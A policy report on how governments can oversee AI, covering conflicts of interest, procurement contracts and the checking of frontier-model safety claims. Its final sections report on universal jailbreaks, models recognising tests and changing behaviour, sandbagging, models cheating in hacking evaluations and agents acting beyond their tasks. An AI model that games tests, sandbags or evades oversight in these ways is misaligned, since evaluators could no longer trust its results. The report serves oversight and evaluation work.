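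Kupor's promise would prevent the most obvious conflicts. But a manager from a cloud company who redesigns an agency's systems can make that company's product the natural choice long before bidding opens, as a vendor can by drafting the requirements. An agency could reduce this risk by having its own engineers review the design, but nearly 20,000 technology workers left the federal government under the administration's job cuts.

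So far the programme is too small to replace them. By late May 2026 it had made 180 to 200 hires, but only ten had started work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Tech Force set out to hire 1,000 technologists last year* (2026). Three or four managers from industry were going through the hiring process. The programme concentrates on modernising government systems. LawAI's *US Tech Force* notes that the programme's listed projects do not include testing frontier models, and suggests adding such work. LawAI also proposes sending existing officials to companies for a year or two, so that the knowledge spreads beyond the new recruits.

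### What outsiders can find out

The public knows who the members of Detachment 201 are and where they work, but the UK Treasury has been more secretive about secondments. According to *Treasury hiding which businesses are placing staff inside it* (Ramsay, 2026), the Treasury said it took in 41 people on secondment and sent out 33 between October 2025 and September 2026. The Treasury refused to name the organisations involved, saying that full details of individual secondments would be personal data.

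The Treasury had released the same information a year earlier. Every secondee on that list who did not come from a public body came from a financial or professional services firm, one of them a lobbyist for the financial industry. Ramsay has appealed against the refusal. Naming a small employer could sometimes identify the person it sent, but the Treasury could avoid this by withholding individual names and grouping the smallest firms by industry. Nothing published shows that an AI company has staff inside the department that controls public spending, but without any employers' names, outsiders cannot tell whether one does.

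Disclosure is the least burdensome safeguard against conflicts of interest, and the others depend on it, since nobody can enforce a recusal without knowing about the interest. But disclosure does little to correct the advice. An official who learns that an adviser owns shares in a vendor still has to decide how much to discount the advice, which is difficult without another source of technical knowledge.

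### Recusal and its limits

Recusal works best when a decision, such as awarding a single contract, has an obvious beneficiary. It works less well when an adviser's whole subject is AI, because so many decisions affect the industry. Clifford's transition terms were meant to deal with this by covering decisions that might help Anthropic indirectly. A rule that broad depends on someone recognising an indirect benefit, and it could exclude the chair from much of ARIA's AI work.

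Recusal can also remove an expert when the government most needs one. A former employee of a developer may know better than anyone else in government how that developer tests its models. One compromise is to let such people explain the developer's methods and suggest questions, while colleagues with no connection to the company run the tests and reach the conclusion.

The details of a recusal rule matter most when nearly all the experts come from a few firms. Suppose a testing body employs twelve specialists, four from each of three developers, and all still own shares in their old company. If each is recused only from decisions about that company, eight can assess each model. But someone with shares in one developer may also gain when the government delays a rival's model. A rule that covered this conflict would exclude all twelve from every decision. If they sold their shares, the narrower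 rule would be enough, and eight could again assess each model.

Selling shares is therefore a good substitute for broad recusal, but it can be expensive for the expert. An engineer with unvested shares, which the company has promised but not yet handed over, may have to give up more money than the government would pay in a year. LawAI expects the problem to be worst for senior managers, who have the most at stake.

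### Waiting periods and the new British rules

A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they take certain jobs or lobby their former colleagues. This weakens the incentive to please a future employer and gives inside information time to go out of date. In AI, knowledge of a particular test may lose much of its value within months, so even a short wait could help protect that knowledge. Contacts may last as long as the former colleagues stay in office, which is a reason to ban lobbying for longer than technical work.

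In the UK, ministers and civil servants at every level must follow the Business Appointment Rules, which govern jobs taken within two years of leaving government. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised on the most senior cases until the government closed it on 13 October 2025. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that Eric Pickles, a former chair of ACOBA, told MPs that the committee was "dead in the water, next to useless". The Civil Service Commission now advises on the most senior officials and special advisers, and the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards deals with former ministers.

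The Cabinet Office minister, Thomas-Symonds (2025), announced that under the new system the prime minister can ask former ministers who seriously breach the rules to repay their severance. This may deter some of them, but a severance payment is likely to be small compared with a senior salary at an AI company. He announced no equivalent penalty for civil servants.

The Civil Service Commission's *Advising on exits* (2025) says that departments still handle the vast majority of applications to take outside jobs, though the commission will now audit their decisions regularly. The commission itself handles only applications from directors general and above. A specialist who designs a secret test of a frontier model probably ranks far below that, so the commission's audits will be more useful if they include the bodies that test and buy AI.

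Ministers also wanted the process to be faster and more lenient. Pat McFadden, then the minister in charge, said that waits of weeks or months put people off government jobs. He asked the commission to simplify low-risk applications and to consider people who apply after starting a new job, provided they admit the mistake. He argued that refusing these late applications could leave someone who had broken the rules working without any conditions.

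Even some researchers who have found favouritism doubt that stricter rules would help. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that cooling-off periods could discourage talented people from becoming patent examiners, and add that the prospect of a better job may make examiners work harder. Similarly, deHaan and colleagues say the SEC would probably have to pay more or settle for weaker lawyers if it closed the revolving door.

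A government could recruit more people from universities, where many researchers have never worked for a developer. But some of them depend on companies for computing power, and fewer have seen how a company prepares a frontier model for release. Paying more would widen the choice of candidates and strengthen the case for asking recruits to sell their shares and stay longer. Tech Force's early-career recruits will earn between $150,000 and $200,000, while an older federal programme for similar people started its Washington recruits at $86,000. But Tech Force does not necessarily expect its recruits to stay in government after two years, and it lets the managers it borrows keep their shares.

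## How do the terms of an AI purchase limit what the buyer can know?

Even a buying team with good engineers and no conflicts of interest can examine only what the seller allows. Much of that depends on the contract, which also covers whether officials may test the system, read the records of what it did, refuse an update or take their data elsewhere. But many AI purchases begin with an offer so cheap that nobody negotiates those terms.

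### One-dollar offers

In April 2025 the US General Services Administration (GSA) launched OneGov, a programme that negotiates one deal with a supplier for every federal agency. That August GSA (2025) announced that agencies could have ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. GSA then announced Google's Gemini at $0.47 per agency, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. According to a GSA spokesperson in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*, ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost agencies $191 per user a year, so an agency with 1,000 users would have paid $191,000.

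During a trial at this price, an agency can see which staff use the tool and where it goes wrong, and can compare several suppliers before committing to one. But the agency learns this only if somebody keeps track, whereas the supplier can count usage automatically. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending, but behavioral dependency might lock in federal workers* reports that Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, expected vendors to base renewal prices on usage during the promotion. He thought this would make prices more transparent. Vendors could also use the usage data to identify which agencies would find it hardest to stop using the tool.

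Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, calls this dependence behavioural lock-in. Agencies may be technically free to switch chatbots, but their staff have built habits and projects around one. She said she would weep if she had to destroy the Claude account that holds her own projects. In a March 2026 paper quoted by FedScoop, she warned that "the leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal" and urged agencies to secure good terms while the offers lasted.

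GSA argues that OneGov gives the government more leverage, because agencies that buy separately get worse prices and inconsistent terms. It says the AI agreements have saved about $1.4bn and given some 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. The real saving depends on what agencies would otherwise have bought. One chatbot for 3.5 million people would cost almost $670m a year at $191 per person, and few agencies would have paid for every employee. GSA chose to pay by usage for USAi, its own platform for government chatbots, because it expected most employees to use it little. If the $1.4bn assumes full price for everyone, it is probably far more than the government would have spent.

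The three promotions were due to end on 30 September 2026. According to the reseller's page for Gemini, customers must renew at a price per user, while the page for Claude listed only the expiry date. For ChatGPT, GSA announced a 27-month agreement starting on 1 October, with 50% off the price of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The agreement has no platform fee or minimum order, so an agency can leave without paying for unused licences. On price, at least, this renewal is better than Tillipman's warning suggested.

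A discount on tokens does not cap the bill. Suppose a department's chatbot answers a million letters a month at two cents each, for a monthly bill of $20,000. If the next version of the model writes three times as much text while working out each answer, the bill could rise to nearly $60,000 with no change in the price per token. The department would need its own tests to know whether the answers had improved enough to justify the increase.

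The British government has also approached AI developers before deciding what to buy, but through memoranda of understanding. It signed one with Anthropic in February 2025 and another with OpenAI that July. OpenAI agreed to explore investment in British AI infrastructure and to share more technical information with the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models. The government agreed to explore where public services could use advanced AI. Neither memorandum is legally binding or commits the government to a purchase. But they bring a developer into discussions about what public services need, well before the government invites rivals to bid. They also mean that a company hoping to sell to the government is volunteering information to the government's testers, two relationships that a government might prefer to keep separate.

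### Buying without competition

Many British AI contracts never go to tender. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) reports that public bodies have signed more than 280 AI deals, worth more than £500m, without a competitive process since Labour came to power in July 2024, and another 42 with only limited competition. Good Law Project is a campaign group, and its data come from Sell to State, a firm that tracks public contracts.

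About 60% of the contracts were below the value at which the law requires a tender (£207,720 for a local council). More than a third were awarded directly or without a published call for competition. Sell to State searched contract descriptions for terms such as "AI", "LLM" and "ChatGPT", so it could include contracts that barely involve AI and miss others that depend on it. It also left out purchases under framework agreements, which are long-term arrangements with pre-approved suppliers. Good Law Project therefore calls its figures conservative.

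The £500m total calls for more caution than the number of deals, because the largest entry, the civil service training deal with KPMG and EY, covers much besides AI. That deal is worth up to £456m, so it makes up most of the total if the dataset counts the maximum.

Conversely, the keyword search missed a £240m contract that the Ministry of Defence awarded to the US data company Palantir without competition. A contract of that size would normally attract rival bids, each with a price, a different approach and reasons to doubt the favourite. The ministry gave up that information, along with the bargaining power of being able to choose another supplier. Palantir may still have been the best choice, but without other bids the ministry and anyone checking its decision will find that harder to judge.

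Competition can also delay a purchase. Senior officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs told federal auditors that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time an AI product may be out of date. A buyer can get some of the benefits of competition more quickly with small paid trials. Maven, a US military programme that uses AI to find possible targets in imagery, gave several vendors relatively small contracts to test their systems before it committed to larger contracts.

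### What officials learn before they sign

American cities have similar thresholds, which can determine whether anyone with technical knowledge sees a purchase. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025), Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees who oversaw AI purchases in seven cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They found participants through personal contacts, and most of the cities were large, so the study provides little evidence about small towns. Five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves.

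These cities acquired most of their AI without a formal tender. Employees used free services, bought cheap subscriptions on a government payment card, accepted donations, or joined a contract that another government had already signed. In one city, departments could buy tools below a certain price without telling the IT office. Another city centrally reviewed anything involving a vendor, including gifts. One procurement director said the thresholds sort projects by risk according to their cost. Cost is a less reliable guide to risk for AI than for office furniture, because even a free transcription tool can send residents' private information to its maker. Johnson and colleagues note that Palantir once gave New Orleans its predictive policing software for free.

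Sales representatives taught many city employees what AI could do, and often left out basic facts unless somebody asked. One team bought a chatbot without considering that it might invent answers, because inaccuracy was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. When cities did ask, many vendors cited intellectual property and refused to disclose details of their training data, accuracy figures for different demographic groups, or even whether they would train their models on the city's data.

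Vendors' answers did not always help cities judge a system. A privacy manager said her department asked vendors for a statistical measure of accuracy but did not know what value would be good enough. Vendors tested their systems on their own private datasets, so cities could not easily compare one vendor's figures with another's. Cities also had to sign a contract before they could try systems that vendors kept behind a paywall. After a system caused problems in use, three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated.

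Some vendors were much more open. One seller of autonomous drones explained where the technology was inaccurate, and the city changed its rules to avoid using the drones there. A different vendor refused to give basic performance figures to a city whose policy required an AI review, and the IT director used his or her authority to reject the system. In cities where reviewers could only advise, purchases often went ahead even when the vendor had not met the city's standards.

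Federal agencies have much larger budgets but face some of the same difficulties. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials at five agencies and examined 13 AI purchases at four of them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that all five had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Officials at Veterans Affairs said this made it hard to choose criteria for comparing bids for a system that helps assess veterans' benefit claims. GAO chose the 13 purchases for their variety, so they do not show how common these problems are across government.

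The purchases that GAO examined show how early mistakes restrict what an agency can do later. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) bought a system that assesses disaster damage from aerial images, but it did not secure the rights to share the results with other federal and state bodies. For another system, which helps communities plan for disasters, FEMA met its deadline by using an existing contract, but that contract did not let it require the vendor to test the system after the purchase. Maven's managers found that their early contracts lacked the requirements needed to hold vendors to account, and added more in later ones.

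An agency needs little expertise to reject software for its price, but a poor accuracy test is harder to notice. The Army turned down AI targeting software for a new combat vehicle because the licence would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle a year, or more than $500m a year for the fleet. Agencies were not reliably recording what they learned about accuracy. FEMA staff found that the damage model did not distinguish well between types of dwelling and told the vendor, but did not document the problem for colleagues who might use the same contract. The four agencies whose purchases GAO examined agreed to start collecting such lessons systematically.

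### Do banks do any better?

Financial firms also buy much of their AI, and they often have more money for specialists than a city does. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, received responses from 196 firms, 105 of which answered every question. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), outside suppliers provided 39% of the firms' AI systems. Among the systems they considered highly material to their business, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024.

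The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that only 24% of firms said they understood these bought-in systems in depth, and that 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, largely because other companies had developed the models. The two questions differ, so the figures cannot show whether understanding has improved or worsened.

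The survey relied on firms' judgements of their own understanding, and the firms that chose to answer may not be typical. A bank may also have no reason to study a tool that summarises meetings. But suppliers now provide more than half of the systems that firms rate as highly material, where relying on a supplier's assurances is riskier. In DIGIT's account of the survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a constraint on using outside AI. If banks have this difficulty too, it seems unlikely that governments could solve it through hiring alone, because engineers cannot inspect what the supplier will not show them.

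A Bank of England (2026) summary of discussions with firms says that contract talks were slow because some AI suppliers were unfamiliar with the rules that financial companies must follow. Several participants suggested that the Bank bring the two industries together to agree on minimum standards. Some also expected changing suppliers to become harder as AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, spread through a firm's main business.

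### Who controls the system after the sale

Much of the AI that governments buy runs on the vendor's computers, where the vendor can change it during the contract. A government that buys ordinary software can end up with AI this way. City employees told Johnson and colleagues that vendors had added AI features under existing contracts and refused to let cities opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but others could not disable features built into software they needed every day. When GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, it also got a chatbot it had not asked for.

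A vendor can also limit how a customer uses its system. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept any restrictions. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then labelled it a supply chain risk, which excludes a supplier from defence work on security grounds.

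Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. On 9 March it asked the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, to review the designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's action on 26 March. She said the law did not support the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential adversary in this way (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting*).

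The appeals court in Washington was less sympathetic to Anthropic and refused on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026). MeriTalk explained that the two rulings together shut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it keep working with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude except in their Pentagon work.

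The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that the main issue was trust. She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines" and said the Pentagon had to act quickly (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a government that did not trust the company's model could simply stop buying it. Dunbar argued that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first, and that the designation also threatened Anthropic's reputation and other business.

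On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and in mid-November the September ruling still stood.

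An army has good reason to worry about relying on a model that its supplier can alter or restrict during an operation. Ending the Pentagon's own contract, as Dunbar suggested, would not have stopped its contractors from relying on the same model. But the worry about control applies to any vendor that can update a model remotely, even one that sets no limits on its use, so excluding one company does not solve the problem. The Pentagon could reduce the problem with any supplier by running a fixed copy of the model on computers it controls and testing each new version before adopting it. The two sides would still have to agree in advance on what the licence allowed.

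The dispute also exposed agencies to a sudden loss of service for reasons unrelated to their own contracts. A civilian office that used Claude to summarise letters had no part in the argument about weapons, but the president's order also applied to it. Such an office would have been much better prepared if it had already tried its work on another model.

### Terms that keep knowledge with the buyer

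Some US federal guidance already covers these problems. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending, told agencies to include contract terms on government data, intellectual property, privacy and vendor lock-in. It also encouraged them to test systems before signing. The table lists the contract terms a buyer would need to keep control of what it knows, some of which go further than this guidance.

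| Subject | What the contract should say |
|---|---|
| Testing | The buyer may test the system before and after signing, and may publish the results |
| Logs | The buyer gets a searchable record of each input, output and model version |
| Model changes | The vendor gives notice and keeps the old version running for an agreed period |
| Limits on use | The vendor lists them before signing and cannot add more without notice |
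| Data and documentation | The buyer owns its data, may share the system's outputs, and receives current documentation |
| Exit | The vendor must help with a trial move to another system during the contract |

The federal guidance says that an agency's test data should resemble real use and be inaccessible to the vendor. This is difficult when the model runs on the vendor's computers, because the test questions have to pass through them. The contract should therefore forbid the vendor from keeping the questions or training on them, and the agency should replace them regularly in case the vendor does so anyway.

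Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance results without the seller's permission. Lawyers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s showed Oracle's database performing poorly. The right to publish matters because most buyers can afford few tests of their own and could use results from other cities. A buyer with that right may still have to withhold details that would help an attacker.

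Logs help an agency find out who an error affected. When the faulty Medicaid software cut off families' health coverage, workers in one state suspected a recent change but had only anecdotes until researchers examined the data. Logs are also a privacy risk because they can contain everything residents told a chatbot, so the contract should limit who can read them and how long anyone keeps them.

Notice of a new model is most useful if the old one keeps running for a while. The agency can then put the same cases through both versions and read every answer that has changed. Otherwise it may have to compare error rates on different sets of cases, and it takes many cases to tell a real difference from chance. If the old version made 20 errors in 400 cases and the new one makes 32 in another 400, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the figures were 100 and 160 errors in 2,000 cases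 each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

An untested exit clause can fail. An agency could adapt Burton's trial run to a chatbot by keeping its instructions and test cases in its own files and running them through a rival model every few months. Before each renewal, it would then know roughly how much accuracy it would lose or gain by switching, and at what price.

Vendors will not accept all these terms from every customer. A small city has little bargaining power, and a purchase on a payment card comes with the vendor's standard terms. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, offers its members a shared vendor questionnaire and a ready-made contract addendum, but neither applies automatically when a city joins somebody else's contract. GSA has much more bargaining power because it negotiates for the whole federal government. It says its new OpenAI agreement includes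 GSA's own terms to protect government data, but its announcement does not mention rights to test the system or notice of model changes.

### When an adviser writes the specification

These terms help only if the agency has asked for the right system, and a firm that helps to write the requirements can write them around its own product. US federal purchasing rules treat this as an organisational conflict of interest. A contractor that prepares the specification or work statement for a competitive purchase generally may not supply what it described. A contractor also should not evaluate its own bid, or a competitor's, without safeguards to protect the government.

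The ban on supplying does not apply to a firm that helped design and develop the system, because the government values that firm's head start. It also doesn't apply if several contractors prepared the work statement, or if the adviser is the only possible supplier. Agency leaders can waive the rules when they think a waiver is in the government's interest. These exceptions are often reasonable, but for advanced AI they could cover many of the cases where the adviser knows far more than the agency. The administration began rewriting federal purchasing rules in 2025, so the details may change.

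The rules also don't cover much of the free advice that vendors give. A company may describe its own product at the government's request and then bid, and a sales demonstration can shape what officials want long before anyone writes a specification. An agency can limit this influence by having its own staff write requirements that describe the result it needs, such as fewer unanswered calls, without naming a technology. It can then publish the draft and ask rival vendors and the people who answer the calls to point out mistakes.

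## What must a government be able to do to check a safety claim?

A contract can give a government the right to test a system, but officials still have to know what to test. Suppose a developer wants to release a frontier model and claims that it "will not give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon". A city that wants a chatbot for its parking office can leave that claim to others, but a government deciding whether to permit the release has to judge it. Doing so involves checking several separate claims that need different kinds of evidence.

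### What the claim contains

The simplest reason to believe the claim would be that the model lacks the ability. Testers can check this with exam questions, longer tasks such as writing laboratory instructions, and uplift studies, which compare people who use the model with people who have only an internet search. Such tests have made it hard to argue that frontier models lack the ability. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote plans for a laboratory procedure called viral recovery. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan as those who had only the internet. The report covers models released up to October 2025, and current ones are more capable.

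A model with a dangerous ability may still be safe to release if its safeguards hold. These include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate filters that screen its answers. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), recent models crossed developers' own thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which triggered stronger protections. A developer in that position has to show that the protections work, because it can no longer claim that the model lacks the ability. The best evidence comes from tests in which skilled people try to break the protections.

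The claim also covers what the model does when nobody asks it to cause harm. An AI agent helping with legitimate laboratory work might suggest a dangerous step unprompted or pursue a goal that nobody gave it, so testers need long, realistic tasks in which they can watch for unrequested actions. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes such behaviour in a test of hacking skills. AISI had given the agents internet access, and in a small number of runs they acted against real people outside the task.

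Finally, somebody should notice if a user gets dangerous help anyway. A government could check this by staging suspicious conversations without warning the developer and measuring how many it detects, how quickly, and how it responds.

These defences can reinforce each other. If safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100 and monitoring catches nine in ten of the rest, only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds unnoticed. But this holds only if the two defences fail independently, and an attacker who can get past the filter may also know how to avoid the monitoring. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can run a copy without filters or monitoring. The safety claim then depends almost entirely on what the model can do.

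### Safety cases

A developer can set out this reasoning in a safety case. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, describes a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It recommends that developers of the most capable models prepare one before deployment.

A safety case starts with the overall claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is specific enough to test. For the biological weapon claim, one branch might be that novices cannot get harmful answers from the model, because a team of expert attackers needed more than 100 hours to break its safeguards and novices are less skilled than that team. An official could challenge each step by asking whether the experts really tried for 100 hours, whether anyone has since published a shortcut, and whether a novice could buy one.

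In November 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive hacking abilities, and in May 2025 it published an example of a safety case based on safeguards against misuse. The first kind of argument fails if testers can get the system to show those abilities. The second can hold even if the system has them, but it fails if the safeguards break or the developer switches them off for some customers.

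The developer decides which routes to harm a safety case covers, and can choose them to suit itself. A sound argument about novices may leave out the trained biologist who needs help with only one difficult step. Officials can guard against this by writing their own list of routes to harm before they open the developer's document, then checking which ones it omits.

### Fixing the threshold before seeing results

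The word "meaningful" could make almost any result look acceptable. AISI's study found an odds ratio of 4.7. If 1% of people would succeed at a task with only the internet, that ratio implies that about 4.5% would succeed with the model. If 10% would succeed with only the internet, it implies about 34%. The increase from 1% to 4.5% breaks a rule against doubling anyone's chances but satisfies a rule against adding more than ten percentage points, so an official who picks the rule after seeing the results can reach either answer.

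In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), AISI set itself the goal of defining in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold. It also explained how to match a test to the harm. If the concern is an inexperienced attacker, the prompts should reflect that person's limited knowledge, and testers could take them from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. Where a direct test would be too dangerous, testers need a harmless substitute and evidence that it predicts performance on the dangerous task.

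Setting the threshold for what counts as failure is a poor task for a government to outsource. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published safety policies, and its first edition noted that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help with biological weapons. A government can learn from these thresholds, but if it simply adopts one, the developer has decided what counts as failure. A realistic picture of who might attempt an attack, and what is stopping them, also often depends on secret intelligence that developers don't have.

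### What each kind of access shows

Once officials know what to look for, they need enough access to the model to find it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. Black-box testers can only send requests and read the output, grey-box testers have access to some of the model's internals, and white-box testers have access to all of them. White-box testers can train the model further and examine its activations, the internal numerical states it passes through as it produces an answer. Testers with less access can still learn a lot if they see the model's written reasoning or use a version without safeguards.

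| Access | What a tester can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Whether ordinary users can get harmful answers from the product as sold | The model's full ability, which refusals and filters obscure |
| Version without safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past its protections | Whether those protections work |
| Written reasoning and logs | Whether a failure was a refusal or real inability; whether the model mentions being in a test; with usage logs, whether the developer noticed misuse | Anything the model does not write down |
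| Weights or activations | Whether the model recognises a test without mentioning it; how easily further training restores removed knowledge or stops refusals | How the company supervises the model and who can use it internally |

No single row covers the whole biological weapon claim. A tester with only the public interface might report that the model refused every question, but this could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that its filters work well. A tester with only the unprotected version might find alarming abilities that no customer could reach. The government needs both kinds of access before release. Charnock and colleagues point out that public interfaces may also limit the number of requests, leaving testers with too few results for firm statistical conclusions.

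A developer can provide the access in the bottom row without handing over a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let testers use some white-box methods while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Deeper access carries risks, because testers who learn how a filter works could leak the method, and people who assess several companies could pass one company's secrets to another. The paper argues that temporary accounts, audit trails and secure review rooms, which other industries already use, can probably keep these risks manageable.

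Testers also need information and time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while white-box access with comprehensive information suits large increases in ability or cases where the decision to deploy depends on the results. The last case applies to a government that can block a release.

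AISI and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. AISI estimated in 2024 that even a light round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that a full assessment with expert attackers can take several weeks. Better tools may have shortened these times, but a government that gets only a few days should say in its conclusions which tests it had to leave out.

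### Drawing out the model's full ability

A model's score depends on how hard the tester tries. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving a model's scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools. With no change to the model itself, its success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, and it needed only about 13% as much text to reach a 25% success rate as it did with a basic scaffold. AISI has also found that standard tests cap the computing power an agent may use, and that raising the cap changes which tasks the agent can solve. A well-funded attacker would use more computing power than these tests allow.

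Testers try different prompts, tools and settings, and sometimes train the model further on the subject. They should do this on practice tasks and keep the final test tasks separate, because otherwise they may tune the system to those questions and overestimate its ability. Further training is especially important when a safety claim depends on the model lacking certain knowledge. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked well as a safeguard, but that its effect did not necessarily survive further training.

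A high score can also mislead. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking skills. If a model finds the answer on the test computer, its score is weak evidence that it could do the work. Someone has to read the record of what the model did, at least for surprising successes and failures.

### Attacking the safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of phrasing or disguising a request so that a model answers it despite its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, and AISI said in December 2025 that it had found one in every system it had tested. A claim that a model's safeguards cannot fail is therefore very hard to believe. Developers can more plausibly claim that breaking them takes a lot of skill and time.

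AISI's evidence supports that weaker claim for some systems. AISI compared two models released six months apart. An expert got the earlier model to answer questions about biological misuse in ten minutes, using a publicly known trick. Getting the later model to do so took more than seven hours and a new method. Protection was often much weaker for other kinds of misuse, and AISI found little relation between a model's capability and its resistance to attack.

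The number of hours an expert needs to break a model's safeguards is a more useful measure than a pass rate, but it goes out of date quickly. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once somebody has automated an attack, the next user may need no expertise. AISI also cautions that when a model complies with a request, this does not show that its answer is correct or that a novice could use it, so officials have to read the results of safeguard tests together with tests of the model's capabilities.

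### Does the model know it is being tested?

Many models can recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages where the model said it might be in a test, the share of runs with covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the share fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that suspecting a test affected the model's behaviour, because the researchers altered the stated suspicion directly. The experiment needed access that ordinary testers don't have.

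Reading a model's written reasoning shows that it suspects a test only if the reasoning mentions this. Anthropic examined the activations of its Mythos Preview model and found signs that it recognised a test in 6.5% of cases, though it said so in only 0.8%. A newer method that translates activations into text found such signs in 16% of cases without any written mention. These figures come from Anthropic's own tools, which can be wrong, and outsiders would need similar access to check them.

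Apollo Research concludes that outside evaluators should get access to a model's activations by default wherever the model might plausibly recognise a test. It also concludes that they should get the same access as the developer's own testers unless the developer can justify giving them less. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from such a rule. But the o3 experiment supports its basic point, because a tester who saw only the final answers could not have made the comparison.

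When a government tests the biological weapon claim, the model may recognise the test and withhold information, which researchers call sandbagging. By December 2025 AISI had confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when instructed to, but it had not found one doing so uninstructed during a test. AISI can look for sandbagging in a model's answers or activations, but both methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task.

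Testers can also reveal who they are to the system they are testing. In April 2026 AISI reported that an open-source agent running in an isolated part of its research platform had worked out AISI's name, inferred an operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. Test environments need to look like ordinary use, and a government should check their realism by comparing the model's behaviour there with anonymised records from real customers.

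### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose a government sends the model 500 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 500 clean results is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 500 times. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.006

The test therefore leaves a 95% upper bound of about 0.6% on the rate of harmful answers. Dividing three by the number of clean trials approximates this bound. If users sent a million similar requests, as many as 6,000 harmful answers would be consistent with a perfect test result.

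| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million similar requests, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 500 | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A developer who claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests will get past the safeguards needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support that figure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the developer would need roughly 47,000 trials in total, with no further failure, to bring it back below 1 in 10,000.

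Most published tests are far smaller because they serve another purpose. For the *Trends Report*, AISI usually repeated each task ten times per model, and 20 times for some laboratory questions with images. That is reasonable for measuring average ability across many tasks, but after ten repeats of a single task without a failure, the true failure rate on that task could still be as high as 26%.

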